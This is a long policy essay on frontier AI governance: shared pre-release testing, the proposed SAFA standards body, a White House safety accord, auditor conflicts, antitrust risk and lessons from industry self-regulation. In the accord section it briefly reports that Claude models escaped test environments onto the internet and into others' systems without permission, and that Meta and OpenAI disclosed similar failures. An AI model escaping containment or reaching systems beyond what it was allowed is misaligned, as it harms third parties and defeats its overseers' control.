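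Exemptions also leave a gap. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that users can download and strip of most safeguards.

### Open-weight developers

A developer that publishes its model's weights has more to lose from a bad test result. It cannot rely on filters or account bans to fix the problem, as a closed model's developer might, so it may have to retrain the model or withhold it. It also gains little from safeguard testing, one of the main services a government centre provides.

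Some duties in the proposed laws don't fit open models. Incident reporting, for example, works only if the developer can see what people do with its model. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that a developer can no longer see this once the weights are released, so a rule based on reporting in effect exempts open models.

An open-weight developer cannot really stay out of a shared test once it has released its model. Anyone can download the model and test it, as the American and British centres did with Kimi K3. If a common method existed, a centre could publish the result beside those of closed models so that customers could compare them. The developer would then have some reason to cooperate beforehand, if only to make sure the testers set its model up properly.

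Developers still need a reason to bring their models to a centre before release. Cloud companies that host open models could provide one by asking for a test result before they offer a new model to customers. People could still download the model elsewhere, but the requirement might matter to a developer that wants businesses to use it. A centre could also offer a quick, confidential capability test, since a small developer may not have the specialists to find out whether its model could provide dangerous information about pathogens.

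### Chinese developers

Chinese developers have the weakest reasons to join an American scheme. Ropes & Gray warned that giving a model to an American signals intelligence agency for classified testing could raise security and data concerns in a foreign developer's own country, and might drive American and foreign AI further apart. A Chinese company would also have to hand its model to a government that wants American companies to stay ahead. Federal contracts would do little to attract a company that Washington already distrusts.

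Lehane recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed in the Financial Times an American-led forum that would set standards, assess risks and make AI technology available only to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules. That access could appeal to countries that have no frontier developer. It offers less to a Chinese company that builds its own models, and Washington would probably not want such a company to have the best American models anyway.

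The parts of the problem that involve matching methods look more promising. A Chinese laboratory could adopt a public rule for counting attempts or reporting a margin of error without giving anything to the United States. It could run the test on its own computers and publish the score. Outsiders could check the result if the model were open, as many of the best Chinese models are, but they would have to trust it for a closed model. A standards body in which China has a vote would be a better host for such rules than the NSA or even CAISI.

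Amodei's November essay praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline requires much less cooperation than a shared test, but both sides will need some common idea of what counts as an incident before they can use it.

American developers can cite competition with China as a reason to stay out of testing, since every week of delay gives Chinese rivals time to catch up. Amodei takes this seriously, and he opposes a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. But he also supports export controls, which slow China down. Mowshowitz agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. That seems right for a test lasting a few weeks, but a rule that delayed every American model by many months would be harder to defend on the same grounds.

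### Voluntary or mandatory testing

OpenAI wants pre-release testing to be compulsory for the most capable models, but it would let developers decide whether to release them. Under its blueprint, Congress would first give the American centre money, staff, classified computers and a permanent legal footing. The testing requirement would begin once the centre was ready, and the centre would evaluate each model and recommend changes. Companies would face penalties for failing to meet their reporting and safety duties, and outside auditors would visit every year.

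In return, federal law would override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same frontier risks. OpenAI argues that one national framework would be clearer than many local ones, and that states should not have to make national security decisions. Both arguments have some force. A state is unlikely to have anyone who can judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons contains secret information.

Timing is a serious difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that if Congress cancelled the state laws before the federal centre had working methods, there would be a period with neither. A House draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan implied about $100 million a year for the centre, ten times its present budget, but the centre would still need time to hire people. Congress could avoid the gap by letting each state rule lapse only when its federal replacement was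 operating. The institute also thought that a centre unable to stop a release was closer to an adviser than a gatekeeper, which might be tolerable for most risks but not for an irreversible catastrophe.

Amodei would go further. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June he said President Trump's executive order should have required testing. Anthropic's framework would let the government block or delay dangerous releases. That month Amodei also wrote that lighter measures had felt like all that was possible in earlier years, but that models such as Claude Mythos Preview had since shown that the risks were undeniable. His November essay proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

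Amodei's case for compulsion is essentially the free-riding problem. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. A voluntary scheme can reward its members, but a careless developer may decide that the rewards are not worth a month's delay, and one such developer could be enough to cause a disaster. Unlike OpenAI, Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum in most areas and leave states free to demand more. That keeps some pressure on Washington, but it also allows the patchwork of state laws that OpenAI wants to avoid.

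Anthropic would gain something from such a law, since its competitors would have to bear costs that it says it already accepts. This is part of why critics distrust its argument, though it does not make the argument wrong. Sacks called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He thinks safety is up to the developers, and CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He would rather rely on product liability than on official approval, so that a company that sold a harmful model would pay for the damage.

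Commentators outside the administration share the suspicion. In the conservative Washington Examiner, Carney (2026) argued in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big business did not need to capture the regulations because it had created them. In the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026) wrote in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that it was foolish to say AI needs no regulation, but he did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

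Liability needs no new agency, does not depend on officials choosing the right test, and affects small firms only when they cause harm. But a large enough disaster would cost more than a company owns, so its managers may take risks they would avoid if the company had to cover the whole loss. Liability also applies only after the harm is done, and only if somebody can show where the harm came from, which may be difficult when an attacker used several models. Mowshowitz calls liability vital but not enough on its own, and Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

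The charge of capture is strongest when it concerns who writes the test. A law can exempt every startup and still favour the large developers if their staff choose the tasks, the number of attempts and the threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology described a neutral law resting on industry-written benchmarks as "in effect, an industry regime". The same danger exists in a voluntary standard, where there may be no public hearing. The institute proposed taking the companies' advice but publishing the methods, having independent experts check them, and leaving the final wording to the public body. These measures would not address Sacks's objection about fixed costs, so the law would still need a threshold that spares small firms.

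## The industry's own standards body and the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. By the autumn of 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning something stronger, a standards authority that could certify auditors and perhaps test models. Six companies had also promised at the White House to bring in outside auditors. Although neither effort is a common security test, either could lead to one.

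### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in 2024. Its early papers described how developers evaluate their own models. In 2025 it turned to assessment by outsiders, whom a company might ask to repeat a test, try a different method or supply expertise it lacks. In March of that year, the members also agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. This agreement may improve security more than any of the papers, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model will sometimes work on a competitor's.

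The Forum cannot make its members follow its advice. It has no inspectors and imposes no fines, and because its members fund it, it probably wouldn't publicly name one that had skimped on testing. A body like this can help companies that already want a common test to agree on one, but it can do little about a company that would rather save the money.

### The plan for SAFA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body, which the United States would create to test the most powerful systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokers under federal supervision. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Hassabis wrote that the money should be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", so that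 the body could afford skilled staff and enough computing power.

The White House reportedly considered a version of this and drafted an executive order for a joint public-private body, but the plan stalled. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) attributes it to a lack of support inside the administration. Both could be true, since officials who disliked the draft could cite the opposition of two prominent executives.

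The White House then reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. That left the plan without the federal oversight the companies had first wanted. In September they decided to go ahead anyway and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They tentatively called the new body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

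OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body and that the idea came from Hassabis. The body's name, launch date and planned tasks, as well as the draft order and the White House's message, come from unnamed sources cited by The Information. In late September SAFA was still a plan, with no announced leader, membership rules or enforcement powers.

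SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify auditors. It would also work out what companies' earlier voluntary promises mean in practice. This last task may be the most useful, because an auditor learns very little from a promise to test a model "thoroughly" until somebody specifies how many attempts to make, which tools to use and how to treat refusals.

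The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The American centre, then still called CAISI in most reports, already does so, but some members doubted it had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add more. Nobody had settled how the two would divide the work. If both tested the same model by different methods, its developer could quote whichever result looked better. It would make more sense for SAFA to collect the companies' money and draft methods, and for the centre to keep the secret questions and run the tests, because it does not sell models.

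The list of possible leaders shows how hard it is to find people who know the field and have no ties to it. According to 李, the candidates for senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Two possible science advisers were Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano. Barnes founded METR, which might one day apply to SAFA for certification. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, the government centre. The working group had not formally approached everyone on the list, so some may never have considered the job.

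### The accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page document at the White House. Reports from December list SpaceX, xAI's parent company, instead of xAI. The White House called the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), while *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

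Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments:

- Each company sets up internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that stop it from getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
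- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The wording about unintended access came after Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and into other people's systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed similar failures.

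Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. They may still accept outside testing, and Microsoft had its own agreement with CAISI. But many businesses use other developers' models through these two companies' cloud services, so the signatories do not include two firms that could ask for an audit before offering a model to customers. Zuckerberg and Huang signed, although they had reportedly opposed the draft order. They may have objected more to a new regulator than to audits.

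Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball found no enforcement mechanism. Zuckerberg called it "a start". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, the accord's only direct link to a shared test. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

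A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force is following up on the accord. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), it adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which ends on February 12, 2027. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. David Sacks, who co-chairs the advisers' council, has dismissed Amodei's plan for legislation as regulatory capture, so the report may not recommend many new rules.

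Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, runs the accord's working group with the national cyber director. A defence undersecretary, Emil Michael, is building a system through which developers would warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. SAFA plans its own incident rules, and several states already have theirs. A company could soon have to describe one incident in four or five ways unless these bodies agree on definitions. The definition of a "control incident" that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October would be an obvious place to start.

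### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force met the six companies and the White House published a schedule. The deadlines below come from Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

| Deadline | Commitment | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | What can the team stop? |
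| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When must the audit be finished? |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Which "critical areas" must the controls cover? |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Must the six companies' standards match? |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | What happens if the committee finds a breach? |

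The roadmaps are also to cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). There is still no deadline for the controls themselves to be fully working.

Each company must hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor will check, which is a little odd. AI auditors will at first have mainly each company's own minimum standards to work from, and these can differ a great deal between companies, whereas financial auditors compare a company's accounts with accounting rules that the company did not write.

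One company's standard might allow a model ten attempts at each hacking task, while another's allows only one. The same model could then score about 89% under the first standard and 20% under the second. Each company's auditor could truthfully report that the company had followed its standard, but a customer who read both reports would not know which company's model was more dangerous.

The companies could easily begin to close this gap in January. If all six standards required a score after one attempt and another after ten, their results would be easier to compare, and no company would have to give up its own test. They could work on the wording through the Frontier Model Forum. In *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, an article on a small news site, Faisal (2026) reports that the task force will deal with the six companies through the Forum instead of contacting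 each one separately. It is unclear how this will work for Nvidia and SpaceX, which did not found the Forum or join it when Amazon and Meta did in 2024.

### Who checks, and who pays them

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. An auditor that depends on a client's fees has a reason to be lenient. Suppose a developer pays it $2 million a year and would keep it on for five years if satisfied. If a harsh report in the first year ends the contract, the auditor loses $8 million in fees. A good auditor may well write the report anyway, since a reputation for leniency would eventually make its work worthless. But there are only a few large developers, so losing even one as a client would hurt its business.

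The board committee could help if it hired the auditor itself. American law has required this for the financial auditors of listed companies since 2002, and bars those auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. An AI auditor that also helps build a developer's safeguards would have a similar conflict of interest, because it might have to report that its own work had failed. The committee's independence has limits, though. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and could replace directors who insisted on delaying an important model.

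Outsiders also need to know how closely the auditor looked. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. The first is an audit of a particular system over a limited period, roughly the best of what outside assessors do now. At higher levels, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the organisation as well as the model. At the top level, they check continuously and use methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper treats the first level as a reasonable baseline for frontier developers today and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Nobody yet has all the tools needed for the highest levels.

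These levels would be a useful addition to the accord. A two-week review of documents and a six-month examination with access to staff and test logs could both count as an external audit, and customers might not know which one they were reading about. Publishing the level would let customers tell the two apart and make it harder for a developer to buy the cheapest audit and advertise it as the best.

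An assurance level mainly describes the evidence an auditor had, and an auditor with full access can still be too lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore want separate protections for auditors' independence. One simple protection would be to publish how much of an auditor's income comes from the developer it is assessing. Readers could then be more cautious about an auditor that gets 60% of its revenue from that developer than about one that gets 5%.

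An independent evaluation clearinghouse could deal with the conflict more directly by standing between developers and their auditors. This would require developers to pay into a common fund and let the clearinghouse choose the auditor, set the fee and receive the report. The auditor in the example would then lose nothing by being harsh, because the developer would have no say in its next assignment. The clearinghouse could also keep results in one format and give test questions to auditors without showing them to developers.

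Good evidence for this kind of arrangement comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) randomly selected some factories for a new system. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging whether an AI model's safeguards are good enough.

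A clearinghouse for frontier AI would have fewer auditors to choose from, and a biology specialist could not stand in for a hacking specialist. Developers would also have to open their systems to people they had not picked. They might reasonably ask to reject an auditor with ties to a competitor, but unlimited refusals would effectively let them choose their own auditor again. A limit of one or two refusals, with written reasons, would probably be enough.

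It also matters who runs the clearinghouse. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic appointed its board, they would still influence the choice of auditors, though less visibly. SAFA's plan to certify auditors has the same problem, since three developers would help decide who is qualified to audit them. The American centre would be more independent of the companies, but it has very little money for extra work. A levy on developers, set in advance and collected regardless of the audit results, could pay for the work without letting any company threaten to withhold funding.

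### Why antitrust law treats tests and release dates differently

Rival companies that set standards together risk breaking the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering whether they did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

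An agreement on how to score a hacking test should usually do well under the rule of reason. It helps customers compare products, and each company still decides what to sell and when. An agreement not to release new models before June is much riskier, because customers have to wait longer for better products and no competitor can win their business by releasing first. A court could see such an agreement as a limit on output.

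Safety is a weaker defence against an antitrust claim than the companies might hope. In the 1970s, a society of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), because antitrust law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public.

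In an older case about timing, the Justice Department accused American carmakers in 1969 of conspiring to slow the development of pollution controls, partly by agreeing to install new devices only on a common date. The companies settled without a trial. A judge might well care that AI developers would be delaying products for the sake of safety, whereas the carmakers were accused of delaying safety equipment. Still, a sensible lawyer would not want to rely on that difference.

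This makes recent public statements from the industry legally awkward. In September, Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported him, according to The Straits Times. After the accord, Huang told reporters that developers were "moving together as one". If several companies then delayed their models at the same time, a plaintiff's lawyer would quote these statements as evidence of an agreement, although they do not prove one.

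Thresholds are harder to classify. Suppose SAFA's members agree that a model scoring above 50% on a hacking test needs stronger safeguards. If each company decides on its own which safeguards to add and when to launch, the agreement is close to an ordinary technical standard. It would be riskier if the members voted on whether a competitor could release its model. To avoid that risk, a body could publish the score and the reasons for the threshold, and leave the release decision to the developer or to a government.

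Congress gave standards bodies some antitrust protection in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. The act requires courts to judge their standards work under the rule of reason. Antitrust plaintiffs can normally recover three times their losses, but a standards body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of starting work pays only the actual losses.

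The protection covers only bodies whose procedures meet the five requirements also set out in OMB Circular A-119. As an authority run by three developers, SAFA would probably fail the balance requirement. The act also protects the organisation but not the companies that take part in it, so even if SAFA qualified, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still face triple damages for their own conduct. Companies in a registered joint research venture can get similar protection under a related law, which might suit a trial in which several laboratories test the same model.

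A public convener can reduce the risk by publishing the agenda, keeping minutes and having a competition lawyer in the room. It can also collect sensitive information, such as how long testing takes, from each company separately, so that no company learns a competitor's launch plans. It can then decide the final text itself, so the result looks less like a bargain between rivals.

However, government approval does not by itself protect companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about and encouraged their plan to support petrol prices, but the Supreme Court ruled that this gave them no immunity. The reported White House message to the three AI companies would probably not protect them either. They could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently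 intends to challenge a plan. A favourable letter would be reassuring, but it would not stop states or private plaintiffs from suing.

The Defense Production Act offers firmer protection. If the president finds a direct threat to national defence, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies, and those that follow it get a defence against antitrust claims. The companies could also jointly ask Congress for a law on release dates, since antitrust law generally does not punish joint lobbying. Such a law is probably the safest way to get the coordinated pacing that Amodei wants, because companies would be delaying models to comply with it rather than with an agreement among competitors.

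### The charge that incumbents would raise barriers

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and whom they would protect. Some people in the industry have similar worries about SAFA, especially on behalf of open-weight developers.

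A voluntary standard can become a barrier even if no law requires it. If cloud companies, insurers or government buyers start asking for a SAFA certificate, a developer without one will lose business. There may also be too few certified auditors at first, and the largest companies could book most of their time. A startup with a safe model ready might then wait months for an audit.

SAFA's supporters can reply that the first round of assessments was not expected to include Meta or most open-weight developers. SAFA would assess them only if their models reached capability benchmarks that it would set. That should keep costs down for small companies. But a developer left out of the first round may also be left out of the first meetings, and could later have to meet a standard it had no part in writing. SAFA could avoid this by giving likely future members a vote from the start and charging fees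 in proportion to revenue.

Another reply is that the leading developers' staff should write the tests because they know most about testing frontier models. Their knowledge is a good reason to consult them closely, but a weaker one for letting them decide, because they also know which version of a test would suit their own model.

Some critics doubt that SAFA will have much effect. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to fears about risk by setting up a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. This worry conflicts with the cartel charge, since a body too weak to restrain its members would probably also be too weak to exclude their rivals. The worst outcome would combine the two problems, with easy tests for the founders and an expensive certificate for everyone else.

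Open membership would not be enough to prevent this. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, a private American standards body, was about to vote on allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring in tall buildings. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies had broken none of the association's rules. A maker of plastic pipe sued one of them, Allied Tube, and won $3.8 million before trebling, and the Supreme Court upheld the company's liability in 1988. The lawsuit took years, and an AI startup might not survive that long. SAFA would therefore need both open membership and a limit on developers' share of the votes.

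## Standards that industries wrote and policed themselves

SAFA's founders modelled it on FINRA, the brokers' regulator. Several other industries have also written their own standards and tried to enforce them. Some of these schemes can put a company out of business, while others can do little more than withdraw its membership.

| Scheme | What prompted it | Who checks | What a firm can lose by failing |
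|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemicals) | The Bhopal disaster of 1984 and falling public trust | At first each firm checked itself; outside auditors since 2005 | Membership of the trade association |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 | The institute's inspectors and staff from other plants | Cheap insurance, and managers' jobs |
| PCI DSS (payment cards) | Theft of card data | Approved assessors at large merchants; most small merchants check themselves | Money, and the ability to take cards |
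| FINRA (brokers) | Abuses by brokers around the crash of 1929 | FINRA's examiners | Money, and the right to do business |
| Screening of DNA orders | A reporter's purchase of smallpox DNA in 2006 | Mostly the companies themselves | Membership of a consortium, and some customers |

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. They required a firm to have a programme for reducing pollution, for example, but let the firm decide the size of the reduction. Each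 firm also graded its own progress. A decade later, one of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme made its members cleaner. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored every plant by how far its emissions were from that figure.

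Suppose similar plants emit 100 units and one plant emits 120, or 20 above the norm. If it is 15 above the norm a year later, it has improved by 5 compared with its industry. This method does not credit a firm for progress that everybody else is also making.

Members of Responsible Care started out dirtier than similar non-members and then improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own earlier record, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But that comparison relied on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of these because membership grew only from 130 to 160. The study is therefore weak evidence that Responsible Care made its members worse and better evidence that it did not make them improve faster. King and Lenox also noted that members might have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them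 look dirtier.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. A trade association that published only its members' progress could have presented the programme as a success, even though non-members' progress was speeding up and members' was not. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) still gives only members' figures, such as a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. An AI standards body could easily make the same mistake if it reported that its members' models had become harder to misuse without checking whether other developers' models had too.

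The evidence on accidents is more favourable. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, or 0.66 when they used a different method to correct for firms choosing whether to join. In separate work on pollution, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16%.

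These results may be consistent. An accident damages a firm's own plant and injures its own workers, so the firm has good reason to act on advice about preventing one. Pollution mostly harms other people, which makes it closer to the free-riding game. If the same is true of AI, a voluntary scheme might help developers protect their weights from theft but do little to get them to keep safeguards that annoy customers.

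Responsible Care also seems to have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others after the programme began. This benefits members, but it could also reduce the pressure on them to become cleaner.

From 2005 the association required outside certification, which many critics had wanted. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. These studies should have had a good chance of detecting a large effect, but they don't prove that certification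 had none.

One likely reason is that the auditors checked management systems. They could confirm that a firm had a procedure for setting and reviewing its pollution goals, but the firm could pass with unambitious goals. The auditors that six AI companies have promised to hire by the end of December could have the same limitation.

### Nuclear plants and their private inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and by December the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They had a strong reason to cooperate, because another accident at any plant might have turned the public against all of them.

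The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO after the 2010 spill as a possible model for oil companies. At that time a team of about 20 people inspected each plant every two years. A third of them were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. They prepared for two weeks, spent two weeks at the plant and took another week or two to write and review their report. They read documents and watched the plant's operators deal with simulated emergencies.

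INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the heads of all 26 companies in a private room and told them every plant's grade. Anyone whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all conference attendees, INPO announced only the plants with a 1.

The mutual insurer that covered the companies' plants against damage also charged less for plants with top grades. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and none had ever tried.

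INPO could also count on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. They sent letters, held meetings and came back for more inspections, but the plant kept running until the NRC shut it down in 1987, more than two years after INPO's first warnings. INPO then convened a panel that condemned the owner's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs. After that other companies took INPO much more seriously.

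INPO's own chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, says that when a member does not respond, INPO's head now takes the matter to the company's chief executive, then if necessary to its board, and may finally suspend its membership. The insurer receives copies of the inspection reports. If INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules and not reported it, it makes sure the NRC finds out. Otherwise INPO keeps its reports confidential, because it thinks plant workers would be less frank if outsiders could read what they said.

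This costs about $110 million a year, an average of $5 million for each of INPO's 22 members. That is 11 times the budget of the American AI testing centre. If five frontier developers split the cost, each would pay $22 million, a small expense for any of the largest.

American nuclear plants have become safer and more reliable since 1979, and the Deepwater Horizon commission gave INPO some of the credit. It is hard to say how much INPO deserves, because every company with a licence has belonged to it continuously and researchers have no outsiders to compare with its members. About half of the country's reactors also passed from price-regulated utilities to independent power producers, and Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved afterwards. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has at times accused INPO of inspecting plants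 too gently and has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

AI developers would find some of INPO's methods harder to copy than others. They could hold a private meeting where each chief executive hears how long testers took to break every company's safeguards. Peer inspection would be harder, because nuclear utilities competed much less than AI companies do. Anthropic would not want an OpenAI engineer reading about its unreleased model. Confidential grades would also leave the public worse off in AI than in nuclear power, where the NRC does its own inspections and publishes the results.

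### Payment cards and enforcement by contract

In 2004 the large card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, agreed on a single set of rules for protecting card data, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It has 12 main requirements, such as encrypting card numbers sent over public networks. The card networks enforce it mostly through contracts. If a shop breaks the rules, the network can fine the shop's bank, and the bank can pass the fine on to the shop. In the worst case the shop can no longer accept cards, which would ruin many businesses.

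Despite this threat, many companies do not keep up with the standard. According to Security Management's *Payment Problems*, full compliance fell from 55.4% in 2016 to 27.9% in 2019. The figures come from Verizon, which sells compliance help and so has some interest in showing that companies need it.

The fall may look more dramatic than it was, because a company that fails even one requirement does not count as fully compliant. If every company has an independent 95% chance of meeting each of the 12 requirements, about 54% (0.95^12) will meet them all. If that chance falls to 90%, only about 28% (0.9^12) will. A fairly small decline in each area could therefore have produced nearly the whole drop. An AI standard with a long list of requirements would have the same problem, so its managers would do better to publish the pass rate for each requirement.

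It is less clear whether compliant companies are safer. Heartland, a payment processor, passed its assessment in 2008 and later discovered that thieves had taken card numbers from its systems. Target, the retailer, passed in September 2013, and thieves began stealing about 40 million of its customers' card numbers that November. Defenders of the standard reply that such companies had stopped complying by the time of the theft. A Visa executive said in 2009 that investigators had never found a breached company that was compliant at the time of the breach.

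This defence may be correct, but it is almost impossible to test. Investigators who look hard at a company after a theft will usually find some requirement that it had neglected, and they do not look as hard at companies that have not been robbed. According to a Verizon report from the mid-2010s, quoted in Digital Transactions, passing an assessment proved only that a company could show compliance "at that moment", for the sample of systems that the assessor had checked. In the same report, 80% of companies failed a check between their formal assessments.

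An AI developer could likewise pass an annual audit and weaken its safeguards a month later. A shared standard could require unannounced checks on the version customers are using.

The card networks have also had to keep revising the rules. Verizon counted 11 updates in about two decades, and companies had until March 31, 2025 to meet the newest requirements of version 4.0.

Contracts could still be useful in AI, because they can bind a company without a new law. The large cloud companies would be the natural equivalent of the card networks. But Google and Microsoft make their own models, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all invested in leading developers. Unlike Visa, which is not a retailer, they would be enforcing the rules partly on themselves and their business partners.

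### The brokers' regulator

The 1929 stock market crash exposed widespread abuses among American brokers. In 1938 Congress allowed them to form associations to police their own members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) took over this job in 2007. Its members fund it, but it has powers that an ordinary trade association lacks.

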